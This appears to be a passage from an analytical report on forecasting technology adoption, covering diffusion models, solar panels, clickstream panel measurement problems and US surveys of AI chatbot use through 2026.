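Solar power is a useful test because its growth depends heavily on government policy. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) fitted the basic Bass model to several countries and found it inadequate in essentially all of them. The fits became satisfactory only with added "shocks", which temporarily speed up or slow down adoption. Sweden and Switzerland needed one shock each, while Germany and France needed three.

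Including shocks in a model helps it fit past data, but a forecaster would have to know the date and size of the next shock. For example, a forecaster who had fitted the first two German shocks perfectly would still have missed the third.

The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* is well known for underestimating solar power. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, describes how successive editions forecast that yearly additions of solar capacity would level off or even fall slightly, but they kept growing. In 2025 the world added a record 511 gigawatts, bringing the total to about 2.4 terawatts, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

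Expecting additions to level off places the inflection point in the present. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted too early also tend to place it there. The agency can fairly reply that it presents its projections as scenarios based on stated policy assumptions, not as predictions. But anyone who used them as predictions was assuming that policies and costs would develop as they did in the scenario.

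The essay's examples are all trends that lasted longer than forecasters expected. It would be just as easy to list trends that ended early, such as the growth in internet hosts, which an exponential curve predicted would reach 24 billion in 2005. For a trend nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. This rule is less helpful for adoption, because the forecaster at least knows the size of the population. For example, a share that doubles every year and has reached 50 percent can double only once more.

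### Home solar in Austin

Souyris and colleagues tested the Bass model against several more detailed models on home solar installations in Austin, Texas. They fitted each model to 33 quarters of data, from 2004 to early 2012, and forecast the next five quarters.

The preferred model simulates how each household without solar panels decides, every quarter, whether to install them now or wait. The household considers the cost after rebates and tax credits, the expected savings on electricity, and the number of neighbors within a mile who have panels. It also anticipates how costs and that number will change. The model adds up the households' decisions to produce the forecast.

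| Model | Average error in new adopters per quarter |
|---|---|
| Household choice, full version | 15.6% |
| Individual adoption rates (hazard model) | 21.8% |
| Household choice, no growth in neighbors' adoption expected | 26.4% |
| Household choice, no looking ahead | 43.4% |
| Bass | 47.2% |

The Bass model did badly because adoption was still early. By 2013 only 6.4 percent of suitable households had installed panels, so the data did not yet have an S-shape. The fitted values of p and q put peak growth in 2028, about 24 years after the data began. The model's error looks smaller as a share of cumulative adoption, at most about a fifth over the five quarters.

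The 15.6 percent error is probably too low, because the researchers tried 30 versions of the household model and used the five test quarters to help choose among them. However, all 24 versions that included neighbors had errors between 14 and 26 percent, so the advantage over the Bass model doesn't depend on which of these was chosen.

The model's accuracy depends on how it represents neighbors. Using the logarithm of the number of neighbors with panels, instead of the number itself, raised the error to 55 percent, which is worse than the Bass model's. Both versions are plausible descriptions of how neighbors influence one another, and a forecaster without later data to test them on could easily have chosen the wrong one.

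The household model also had a great advantage because the researchers did not have to estimate the size of the market from the growth curve. They used home values, house sizes, tree cover and sunlight to identify 42,384 homes that might adopt. There is no comparable register of adults who have a use for a chatbot.

### Borrowing from earlier products

If early data can't separate the growth rate from the ceiling, a forecaster can take the growth rate from earlier products. The averages from the 213 applications that Sultan, Farley and Lehmann compared in 1990 are one possible starting point. Peter Lenk and Ambar Rao proposed a Bayesian method that year that starts from the pattern among earlier products and gives more weight to the new product's own data as they accumulate.

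In its simplest form, the method is a weighted average:

q = (q₁/s₁² + q₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here q₁ is the average among earlier products and s₁ is their spread, while q₂ is the estimate from the new product's data and s₂ is its standard error. Suppose earlier products had an average q of 0.38 with a spread of 0.10, and the new data suggest 0.60 with a standard error of 0.30. The combined estimate is 0.40, so the new data barely change the estimate. Once their standard error falls to 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.56.

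This makes the estimates more stable but can also make them wrong. If the new product spreads faster than earlier ones, the method will lower the estimate of q, and the fitted ceiling may rise to compensate. In the earlier example of the 40 percent product, a forecaster who borrowed the slower growth rate would have put the ceiling at 90 percent.

Before launch, a forecaster can rely only on earlier products. In one well-known example, Bass and colleagues forecast satellite television subscriptions in the United States from 1994 to 1999. They asked managers whether growth would look more like that of color television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. The results were promising, but there were only five observations to check them against.

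In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran a much larger test. They used 23 products launched in the United States before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, to forecast sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras and smartphones. They tested four methods and several variants on 210 yearly observations.

All the methods tended to have high percentage errors. Published average parameters did worse than values the researchers estimated from their own data. Averaging several earlier products worked better than relying on the single most similar one, but using more than five or six added little.

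These were forecasts of sales, which include replacements and second purchases, so forecasts of adoption might have been more accurate. Choosing comparison products would still be difficult. A recent product is more likely to reflect how people buy things now, but its sales history may be too short to give reliable parameters. Older products have longer histories, but their markets may have been very different.

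### Setting the ceiling from outside evidence

Goodwin and colleagues note that most researchers who use earlier products borrow only p and q from them, and set the ceiling using surveys, population data or judgment. This avoids estimating the ceiling from early growth, but it helps only if the outside evidence is good. Surveys of purchase intentions, for example, tend to overestimate how many people will buy.

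*Forecasting the development of the market for business telephones in the UK*, by Islam and Meade, tested models that tied the ceiling to economic conditions. The models looked promising when they used the actual future values of the economic variables, but much of their advantage disappeared when those values had to be forecast too. A chatbot forecast that depends on future prices or incomes would face the same problem.

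Another approach is to estimate how widely people will own a product from its characteristics. For *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate 65 technologies on usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment and social influence. They then predicted household ownership of each technology from its ratings and age, using a model fitted to the other 64.

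Forecasts based on age alone had an average error of 14.4 percentage points. Adding people's ratings reduced the error to 12.0 points, while adding ratings from the AI models GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 instead reduced it to 7.5 or 7.1. But the AI models made their ratings in 2026, when they could already know which products had succeeded. The researchers checked whether this had influenced the ratings and found no sign that it had, but they could not test it directly on the 65 technologies. The improvement from human ratings is therefore safer evidence, though it is smaller.

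The ratings did not help predict how ownership would change. From 2022 to 2025, a forecast based only on a technology's age and its ownership in 2022 was off by an average of 2.6 points. Adding any of the three sets of ratings left the error almost the same. Ownership of most of the products barely changed over those three years, so this was a weak test.

Vartanova and colleagues also published forecasts for 11 new products in 2027, all below 8 percent ownership. For the 1X Neo, a humanoid home robot, the forecasts based on the two AI models' ratings were 1.0 and 0.4 percent. These forecasts will be a better test because the researchers made them before anyone knew the results.

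### Averaging forecasts and reporting intervals

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can average several. In Meade and Islam's 1998 simulations, combined forecasts tended to do better than the individual models. Averaging helps when some models forecast too high and others too low, but much less when a temporary slowdown leads all of them to predict saturation too early.

Christodoulos and colleagues used ARIMA to forecast the next year, added that forecast to the data as if it had been observed, and refitted a logistic curve to the extended data. They tested this on worldwide broadband and mobile phone use, starting with eight years of half-yearly data.

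In the first broadband test, the error one year ahead was 5.5 percent for the logistic curve, 1.0 percent for ARIMA and 0.6 percent for the combination. The combination beat both other methods in all eight tests, but the tests covered overlapping periods and only two technologies. Errors this small are easier to achieve one year ahead than further ahead.

A forecaster can also report a range instead of a single number. Meade and Islam (1995) argued in *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* that planners who use medium- and long-term forecasts need such ranges. Yet Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) found in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable* that the literature on new products rarely included them.

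The usual interval from a single fitted curve is often too narrow, as the example of solar panels in Catalonia suggested. A better range would come from the errors of past forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used this approach for technology costs, with back-tests from many starting dates, usually using five years of growth data.

Researchers could do the same for adoption. Suppose they back-test forecasts for 100 technologies at a similar stage, and in 80 of them the true ceiling is between 0.8 and 1.9 times the estimate. An estimated ceiling of 50 percent of adults would then have an 80 percent range of 40 to 95 percent. That range would be wide, but it would account for the possibility that the curve was wrong. Calculating it would require data on many technologies, because repeated forecasts for the same technology tend to be wrong in the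 same direction.

### Technologies that failed

A forecast range based on past errors is only as reliable as the reference class, the set of technologies those errors come from. Failed products often leave little data, so a reference class may consist mostly of successes. Langrené and colleagues give the example of the Dvorak keyboard, an alternative letter layout that appeared in 1932 and never caught on. A historian choosing important office technologies would probably include the typewriter and the computer but not the Dvorak keyboard.

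Suppose 100 technologies each reach 5 percent of households. Thirty go on to pass 70 percent, six level off between 50 and 70 percent, and the other 64 never reach 50 percent. The chance that a technology at 5 percent will pass 70 percent is therefore 30 percent, but a forecaster who studied only those 30 would put that chance at 100 percent.

This survivor problem shrinks as adoption rises. In the example, 30 of the 36 technologies that reached 50 percent adoption (83 percent) went on to pass 70 percent. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so the right comparison is with all technologies that reached half the population, including those that stopped spreading soon afterwards. Epoch AI's comparison leaves out technologies that never reached 70 percent, so it can't show how often adoption stalls between 50 and 70 percent.

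Choosing products that fit the model can cause a similar bias. For practical reasons, Goodwin and colleagues excluded potential comparison products if they had fewer than five sales figures or if the Bass model gave nonsensical values for them. Their list still included commercial disappointments such as the laserdisc player. But products that disappeared quickly or had erratic sales were more likely to be excluded, and a new product may turn out to be one of those.

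### How far ahead the methods have worked

The tests differ too much to support a single ranking of the approaches, but they show how much data each approach had and how far ahead researchers checked its forecasts.

| Approach | Earlier data on the product | Furthest forecast tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple growth curves, telephones | 20 years | 10–11 years | Better than flexible curves |
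| ARIMA combined with a logistic curve | 8 to 9.5 years | 1 year | Errors below 2% |
| Household choice, Austin solar | about 8 years | 15 months | 15.6% error in new adopters |
| Comparison with earlier electronics | None | Up to 14 years | High errors |
| Ownership in 2022 and product age | One survey | 3 years | Average error of 2.6 points |

The best-supported forecasts are for about a year ahead. The three-year result is also encouraging, but mainly because ownership of most of those products changed little. The telephone test covered a much longer forecast period, but it started with 20 years of data and mainly shows which curves did better.

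None of these tests shows that a forecaster can reliably estimate a ceiling from four or five years of growth. Simple curves, ARIMA and combinations of them are reasonable tools for forecasting next year's adoption of a young product still spreading quickly. A forecast of its eventual reach has to rely more on outside evidence about who could use it, and should give a wide range.

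## What clickstream panels see and miss

The adoption forecasts with the best record extend a product's recent growth by about a year, so they depend heavily on accurate measurements of that growth. For AI tools, many of these measurements come from clickstream panels, which provide new figures every month. If the share of use that the panels capture falls, growth will look slower than it is.

### From browser records to a population estimate

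A clickstream panel is a group of people who agree to let a company track them. Bosch and Revilla (2022), in *When survey science met web tracking*, call the tracking software a meter. It can be a phone app, a browser plug-in, or a setting that routes a device's internet traffic through the company's server. Someone with two browsers and a phone may need three meters. Each one sends the company the web addresses the person opened and the times they opened them.

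An analyst then turns the list into a measure such as "used a chatbot this month" by deciding which sites count and what counts as a visit. Different choices can produce very different measures. Bosch and Revilla built 3,573 plausible measures of how much online news people read, and the average correlation between them was only 0.40 in Spain and 0.51 in Italy. Chatbot use is easier to define because most of it takes place at a few web addresses.

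A panel's members rarely match the population, so the company gives more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose 700 of a panel's 1,000 members are under 50, and 40 percent of them visited a chatbot, compared with 20 percent of the older members. Overall, 34 percent of the panel visited one. If only half of the population is under 50, the weighted share is 30 percent. In a country of 100 million adults, the company would report 30 million users.

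Large providers add other data to their panels before scaling up to estimate total traffic. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study, uses figures from Semrush, which sells web traffic data and marketing software. Semrush combines panels with server logs and tracking codes embedded in websites, then uses machine learning to estimate visits and visitors. The algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much of an estimate comes from the panel and how much from the model.

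### Who joins and which devices they connect

Many people refuse this kind of tracking. When the panel company Netquest invited people in nine countries to install a meter that records their browsing, 28 percent accepted in the United States and 53 percent in Colombia. Weighting can correct the panel's mix of ages, but if people interested in technology accept more often than others their age, the panel will still have too many of them.

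Some panels recruit by random sampling. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* draws on a month of browsing records bought from one such panel, run by the research company Ipsos. Most commercial panels are opt-in, so nobody knows how likely a given person was to join. Datos, which produces the most quoted figures on American AI use, says in a listing on the data marketplace Datarade that its panel is opt-in.

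Panels also lose members. Pew's researchers started with 1,254 people who had answered a survey in November 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, 1,102 of them were still active in the tracked panel in March 2025, 992 agreed to share their browsing records, and 900 went online with a tracked device that month. That final group was 28 percent smaller than the one surveyed 16 months earlier.

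Measured adoption will change if a company replaces panel members who leave with people who differ from them. It can also drift from actual adoption while the membership stays the same, because late adopters of AI differ from early ones. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* cites a finding by Similarweb, another seller of web traffic data, that the share of generative AI users under 35 fell from 61 percent in May 2024 to 50 percent in May 2026. An unweighted panel with too few older members would have overstated AI use at first and then missed much of the later growth.

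People who agree to join a panel often leave some of their devices untracked. Bosch and Revilla found that between 80.5 and 85.7 percent of participants in Netquest panels in Italy, Portugal and Spain had at least one untracked device or browser. Their simulation suggests that this lowered the measured time people spent online by about 14 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the simulation ignored people who had only some of their computers or phones tracked.

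Some users look like non-users in the data, which matters more for an adoption forecast. About 12 percent of the Spanish participants and 19 percent of the Italian ones used Twitter only on devices the panel didn't track, so their use went unrecorded. For Facebook the share was 7 to 8 percent. Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering digital trace data biases* that gaps in tracking depend mainly on the number and type of devices people use, and much less on who they are. Weighting the data by age, sex or education therefore won't remove the error.

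Shared devices cause an error in the opposite direction. More than 60 percent of the desktop computers used in Netquest's Spanish panel were shared to some degree. If a teenager uses ChatGPT on the family computer, the panel may record a parent as the user. The share of devices on which ChatGPT is used can therefore be higher than the share of people who use it.

### Phone apps, work computers and embedded AI

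Some of the meters that Bosch and Revilla reviewed could record that a person had opened a phone app, but none could record what the person did inside it. Apple doesn't allow tracking apps on iPhones, so panels have to reroute the phone's internet traffic and use an algorithm to guess which traffic came from the user and which from background activity. In Italy and Spain, the gap between the time people said they spent online and the time the meter recorded was about 57 minutes larger for panel members tracked on Apple devices.

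Apps matter more for chatbots every year. In *AI Assistants Go Mobile* (2025), the measurement company Comscore reports that the number of people using 117 AI tools on mobile devices rose by 5.3 percent in the three months to mid-2025, while use on computers fell by 11.1 percent. A panel limited to computers would have shown AI use falling. Some of the drop on computers was probably seasonal, since students use chatbots for schoolwork.

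The audience for AI assistants also shifted toward mobile over a full year. Comscore's *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* (2026) reports 54.3 million mobile visitors to the leading AI assistants in December 2025, up 107 percent in a year, and 83.0 million desktop visitors, up 18 percent. The combined count grew about 42 percent, although it double-counts people who used both. Desktop's share of the total fell from 73 to 60 percent, and a desktop panel would have captured less than half of the growth.

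Clickstream panels can also miss AI use at work. Pew's researchers warn that their data may leave out work devices, because panel members registered their personal ones. Employers also have good reasons to keep tracking software off their machines. Liu and colleagues add that web traffic data miss companies that run AI models internally or connect to them directly from their own software. If AI is spreading fastest at work, a panel of home computers will understate its growth.

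A clickstream panel can miss embedded AI even when it records the page, because the address looks like that of an ordinary search. Pew's researchers dealt with this by retrieving the text of the pages people had visited. In March 2025, 13 percent of the 900 panel members visited the website of a chatbot or another generative AI tool, while 58 percent made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Counting the summaries as AI use would make AI's measured reach more than four times as large.

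### The Datos desktop figures

Datos has tracked American AI use since January 2023, and the audience research company SparkToro publishes and interprets the results. SparkToro's *New Research* covers visits to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek. The later figures in this table come from two articles on the marketing news site PPC Land, *Traditional search holds steady while query language evolves* (2026) and a report from April 2026.

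| US desktop measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Used any of the six tools in a month | 8% (early 2023) | 38% (mid-2025) |
| Used them at least ten times in a month | 3% (January 2023) | 21% (June 2025) |
| Visited ChatGPT in a month | 37.1% (September 2025) | 34.8% (March 2026) |
| AI share of desktop activity, monthly series | 0.77% (December 2025) | 0.93% (March 2026) |
| AI share of desktop activity, quarterly series | 1.31% (early 2025) | 1.65% (early 2026) |

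SparkToro's headline refers to Americans, but its data describe desktop devices. SparkToro had no data on phone apps, and it left out its data on phone browsers because people use AI tools much more on computers and including phones would have made adoption look low. Excluding phone browsers raises the measured level of AI use and hides any move from computers to phones.

The last two rows are easy to confuse. In January 2026, Datos reported that AI tools made up less than 1 percent of desktop activity. Three months later, Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's chief executive, said they received less than 2 percent of visits. AI use had not doubled in between; the first statement matches the monthly series and the second matches the quarterly one. The quarterly figure of 1.65 percent is far above both the December and March monthly readings, so it can't be a simple average of the monthly figures, and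 the two series must count something differently.

The quarterly and monthly series also show different growth rates. The quarterly share rose by 26 percent in a year, while the monthly share more than doubled in the 14 months from January 2025. An earlier article, PPC Land's *AI tools stabilize at 1.3% while traditional search hits yearly peak*, based its claim of stabilization on the quarterly series, although the monthly share it also quoted had tripled in 17 months.

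SparkToro suggested that adoption might level off within 12 to 24 months, noting that use of the six tools had not grown by 10 percent or more in any month since September 2024. But at 10 percent a month, the share of desktop devices using them would have gone from 38 to 100 percent in less than 11 months, so monthly growth had to fall below that rate whatever the ceiling was. Growth had averaged only a little over 5 percent a month since early 2023.

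The fall in ChatGPT's share is harder to dismiss. Search Engine Land's *Why AI adoption may look bigger than it really is* reports Fishkin's view that consumer use may have plateaued while professionals adopt more AI. The decline continued in Europe, where ChatGPT's share of desktop users had dropped by at least four percentage points by the second quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. However, Gemini's share of American desktop users rose from 8.7 to 16.1 percent between September 2025 and March 2026, and Claude's reached 8.5 percent. Some people who stopped visiting ChatGPT's website probably switched to a competitor, and others may have moved to the ChatGPT app.

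Other panels give different figures. Datos found that 25 percent of American desktop users visited ChatGPT in January 2025, almost twice the 13 percent of Pew's panel who visited any generative AI site two months later. Pew's figure is a share of people, including those who seldom use a computer, which probably explains some of the gap. Differences in who joined the two panels may explain more of it.

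The growth rates also differ. Comscore reported that ChatGPT's desktop visitors grew by 83 percent during 2025, while Fishkin put the growth at less than 50 percent in the Datos data. Comscore (2026) still showed ChatGPT up 55 percent year over year in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster could reasonably use either company's data, and the choice could change their view of how close ChatGPT was to its ceiling.

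### How falling coverage creates a false ceiling

Figures in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) suggest that a measuring method's coverage, the share of real use it can detect, can fall quickly. Between November 2024 and November 2025, ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times, according to Similarweb, while its weekly users grew about 3 times. Epoch AI suggests that people may have moved to phone apps, which these traffic figures leave out.

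If use triples while the panel's coverage halves, measured growth is 3 × ½ = 1.5. For example, a service might receive 100 million visits a month, 80 percent of them through its website. A year later it receives 300 million, but only 40 percent come through the website. The panel records a rise from 80 million visits to 120 million.

The real change in coverage could have been larger or smaller, because the comparison is between visits and users. Liu and colleagues found that visits per ChatGPT user rose by 50 percent in the year to April 2025. If they rose as much during Epoch AI's period, total visits grew 4.5-fold and coverage fell by two thirds. But website visits per user may have fallen because people split their tasks between the website and the app.

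Comscore's data suggest that ChatGPT's users did not simply move from computers to phones. During 2025, its mobile visitors grew by 84 percent and its desktop visitors by 83 percent, so the balance between them hardly changed. This evidence is strong only if Comscore's December count included apps, as its mid-2025 count did. It may not have, because the December mobile total was well below the mid-2025 one. Geography could also explain part of Epoch AI's gap, because ChatGPT's daily users in India grew sevenfold in a year and most Indians go online by phone.

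Whatever the cause, falling coverage distorts a fitted curve in a predictable way. If N is true use, c is coverage and M = cN is measured use, then

(1/M)·dM/dt = (1/N)·dN/dt + (1/c)·dc/dt

The measured growth rate of use is the true growth rate plus the growth rate of coverage (the share of use the panel captures), which is negative when coverage falls. Measured use peaks when coverage is shrinking as fast as true use is growing, even if adoption is still far below its ceiling.

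The next table shows a hypothetical product whose true use follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 80 percent of adults. The panel detects 80 percent of users at first and loses a quarter of its coverage each year.

| Year | True use | Coverage | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 80% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 60% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 45% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 34% | 18.6% |
| 4 | 67.8% | 25% | 17.2% |

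A logistic curve through the first three measured figures levels off at 23 percent. A forecaster who knew that the panel originally detected 80 percent of users might correct for this and raise the ceiling to 29 percent. But 38 percent of adults already use the product by then. The correction would have given exactly the right ceiling if coverage had stayed at 80 percent. Over the next two years, measured use levels off and then falls, which would seem to confirm the forecast.

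Semrush's estimate of ChatGPT's monthly visitors rose only from 378 million in April 2023 to 391 million in April 2024. That pause would have misled a forecaster into thinking the market was close to saturation, but a year later the estimate was 555 million. OpenAI released its phone apps between May and July 2023, so some users may have left the website for them. The novelty may also have worn off for a time. The visitor counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

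The best remedy is to measure coverage repeatedly. In its summary of a study by Bosch Jover and colleagues, the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science recommends comparing tracked behavior with what the same people report in surveys. A panel company could ask its members every few months whether they had used a chatbot in an app, at work or on another device. Even rough answers would show whether coverage was falling.

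### The predicted collapse of Facebook

A well-known forecast failed for much the same reason. In January 2014, John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler, doctoral students at Princeton University, predicted that Facebook would lose 80 percent of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Their paper, *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated a social network like an infectious disease. In their model, people joined through contact with users and left through contact with people who had already left.

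Cannarella and Spechler didn't have a suitable series of user numbers, so they used how often people searched Google for a network's name. The model fitted the rise and fall of searches for MySpace, an earlier social network, very well. Searches for Facebook had been declining since a peak around the end of 2012, and the fitted curve continued that decline into a collapse.

A Princeton paper forecast Facebook's decline from falling Google searches for the site. Data scientists at Facebook replied by using similar methods to project that Princeton would have no students by 2021. Facebook reported 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 and 2.13 billion at the end of 2017. Searches had fallen because people no longer needed Google to find a site they used every day. By the end of 2013, more than three quarters of Facebook's users visited it on phones, many through its app.

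The test on MySpace could not have revealed the problem, because MySpace lost most of its users before phone apps became the usual way to reach a social network. Google also reports searches for a term as a share of all searches, so the figure can fall when people search more for other things. The Datos figures for AI's share of desktop activity have the same weakness. They would fall if people watched twice as many videos on their computers and used chatbots as much as before.

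Cannarella and Spechler's forecast of Facebook's decline is only a loose precedent for today's panels. They relied on searches for the site's name, which are a much weaker sign of use than the chatbot visits that panels record, and they assumed that people would abandon Facebook as they had MySpace. But a desktop panel would also show a false decline if people kept using a chatbot after they stopped opening its website.

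### What panels do better than surveys

SparkToro fairly argues that people are bad at estimating how often they use internet tools, and recorded visits do avoid errors of memory. But its claim that clickstream data "can't be faked or mistaken" goes too far, because Bosch and Revilla documented untracked devices and shared computers. Surveys can also ask about apps, use at work and AI summaries, all of which a browser meter may miss.

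Panels are better than surveys at following individual tools. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, got little use before it released a new model in early 2025. Liu and colleagues showed from panel data that by April it was receiving 296 million visits a month, more than any chatbot except ChatGPT. A survey written the previous autumn would probably not have listed it as an answer.

Clickstream panels can also separate how many people use a tool from how often they use it. In the year to April 2025, ChatGPT's monthly traffic grew by 113 percent. Liu and colleagues split this into 42 percent more users and 50 percent more visits per user (1.42 × 1.50 = 2.13). More than half of the growth came from people using ChatGPT more often. Search engines also gained more from frequent use than from new users. Visit counts alone would have greatly overstated how fast ChatGPT's user base grew.

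The same data cover countries where surveys of AI use are rare. In April 2025, 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income ones. Panel error alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, although virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, can distort the figures for small countries.

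*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD study, used Similarweb data to estimate monthly use across 37 countries. It counted each visitor to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini once and divided the total by population. Average use rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. In Singapore, it rose from 36 to 63 percent. These figures leave out people who use only the apps.

The OECD team checked its estimates, which averaged 27 percent for late 2025, against other sources. A European Union survey found just under 33 percent, and Microsoft estimated 30 percent, though for somewhat different countries and longer periods. Across countries, the OECD estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with the survey and 0.78 with Microsoft's figures. A correlation of 0.63 means that one measure accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the other. These correlations support using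 the panel to rank countries, but they don't test whether it measures growth accurately, which forecasters need to know.

The two studies differ on session length. According to Semrush, the average ChatGPT session rose from 7 to 15 minutes in the year to April 2025. Similarweb's figure for the three chatbots rose only from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to 5.5 in early 2026. ChatGPT accounts for most chatbot traffic, so the difference probably comes from how the companies measure a visit.

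Historical panel data can also mislead. ChatGPT moved to a new web address in May 2024, which temporarily made Semrush count some traffic twice. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing one April with the next. Semrush also revises its past figures when it updates its algorithms, so joining an old download to a new one can create a false jump. These revisions complicate back-tests too, because today's figures may differ from those a forecaster would have had at the time.

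### Who sells the data

Most of the companies that publish these figures also sell the data or products that use it. Semrush took a stake in Datos when Datos launched, according to MediaPost's *Jumpshot Vet Eli Goodman Cofounds Datos, Challenge Is Sourcing New Data Sets*, and now owns it. Semrush (2025) announced in October that it was building Datos's data into the products it sells to large companies' marketing departments.

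SparkToro's software uses the Datos panel. SparkToro's article on AI adoption advises readers to study their own customers' habits, which the software does, and Fishkin calls this advice "somewhat self-serving". Semrush owns Search Engine Land, which reported Fishkin's theory of a consumer plateau and disclosed the ownership at the end of its article. Ipsos, whose panel Pew used, agreed in 2025 to use Datos data in a separate audience measurement service (Datos, 2025).

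Because of these ties, several reports of the same plateau may all use data from one panel, and the companies best placed to measure that panel's coverage have little commercial reason to publicize the gaps. Firms that sell search marketing tools also benefit when customers believe that search still matters. None of this shows that the figures are wrong. OpenAI's user counts are the obvious check on the panels, but OpenAI also benefits from reporting large numbers.

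## AI adoption forecasts and how they have fared

Surveys and company user counts offer a separate check on how fast AI is spreading, because they don't depend on which web visits a panel can record. The weakness of surveys is that every pollster asks a different question. Two polls from February and March 2026 put daily or near-daily use of AI among American adults at 24 percent and 8 percent, so a forecast of 15 percent would have been far too low or far too high depending on which poll was used to judge it.

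### Surveys of American adults

In August 2024, Pew asked people whether they had ever used an AI chatbot, and 33 percent said they had. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked adults, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" and 49 percent said yes.

Two weeks later Ipsos, working with Epoch AI, showed 2,021 adults a list of AI services and asked which they had used in the past week. Half had used at least one, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026).

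Edison Research, part of the polling firm SSRS, also measures weekly use. SSRS's *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026) puts it at 52 percent for February. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) puts it at 65 percent, or about 175.5 million adults, by May. The research organization NORC asks how often people use AI "for personal activities". NORC's *AmeriSpeak AI Adoption Report Q2 2026* (2026) shows that the share who had never done so fell from roughly half in April 2025 to 38 percent that November.

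| Date | Test of use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Has ever used a chatbot | 33% |
| November 2025 | Has ever used AI for personal activities | 62% |
| February 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot | 49% |
| February 2026 | Used a major AI platform in the last week | 52% |
| March 2026 | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| May 2026 | Used a major AI platform in the last week | 65% |

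Joining these figures into one curve would show AI use nearly doubling, falling by 13 points and then recovering within three months. Differences between the questions asked could explain almost all of that movement.

The February and March figures also look impossible at first, because weekly chatbot users are a subset of all chatbot users, so their share should be lower than Pew's 49 percent. In Pew's own data, about 34 percent of adults used a chatbot at least several times a week and another 15 percent used one less often, so weekly use was between 34 and 49 percent.

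Embedded AI probably explains much of the difference. In the March edition of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), people who named a service that is also built into other products were asked how they had reached it. Among Gemini users, 47 percent had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results, while 39 percent had typed a question into Gemini's website or app. Among users of Microsoft's Copilot, 61 percent had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word. Some of these people would presumably have told Pew that they don't use a chatbot.

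Edison's 13-point rise in three months, from 52 to 65 percent, is harder to explain, because the company was comparing its own surveys. Pew had recorded a 16-point rise over a year and a half, and surveys of workers showed much slower growth that spring. Edison's series only began in 2026, so there is no earlier record of how much it normally moves. Forecasters should be reluctant to base a growth rate on this rise until another repeated survey shows a similar one.

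### Two measures of daily use

The gap between 24 and 8 percent is much too large to be sampling error, which was about two points in each poll. It comes mostly from how the pollsters asked about frequency.

Pew asked chatbot users how often they use one: almost constantly, several times a day, about once a day, several times a week, or less often. The first three answers count as daily use. Ipsos (2026) asked people who had used an AI service in the past week how many days they had used one. Thirty-four percent said one day, 49 percent said two to five days, and 16 percent said six or seven days. About half of adults had used an AI service that week, so those who used one on six or seven days were about 8 percent of all adults.

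A consultant who uses ChatGPT several times every working day but never at weekends would count as a daily user on Pew's scale, under "several times a day", but would fall into the middle group on Ipsos's scale, having used it on five days.

That middle group contains about 25 percent of all adults. The two polls would agree exactly if just under two thirds of the group called themselves daily users when asked about their habits. That share seems high, so people may also overstate their habits. Pew's scale makes this somewhat more likely because it has nothing between "about once a day" and "several times a week", so someone who uses a chatbot four or five days a week has to round up or down.

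The Ipsos answers also give a rough estimate of how many people use AI on an average day. If the middle group used it on an average of 3.5 days a week and the top group on 6.5, then all users averaged about 3.1 days a week. That means about 44 percent of users, or 22 or 23 percent of all adults, used AI on an average day. The share of adults would be 21 percent if the middle group averaged three days, and 24 percent if it averaged four.

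In the same poll, 8 percent of adults use AI nearly every day, while about 23 percent use it on an average day, which is close to Pew's figure. Pew's old surveys of search engines measured use on a typical day, so the higher figure is the right one for comparing the spread of AI with that of search.

### Changes in wording

Forecasters can work with almost any survey question if pollsters keep asking it, but pollsters have often changed their questions about AI just as the series were becoming long enough to use.

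From 2023 to 2025, Pew Research Center asked, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" In 2026 it asked which of several chatbots people "ever use". *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) marks the change with a dotted line on its chart. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up should answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording probably lowers the measured share, although listing several chatbots may also affect the answers. The question about chatbots in general changed in the same way, so the rise from 33 to 49 percent may understate growth.

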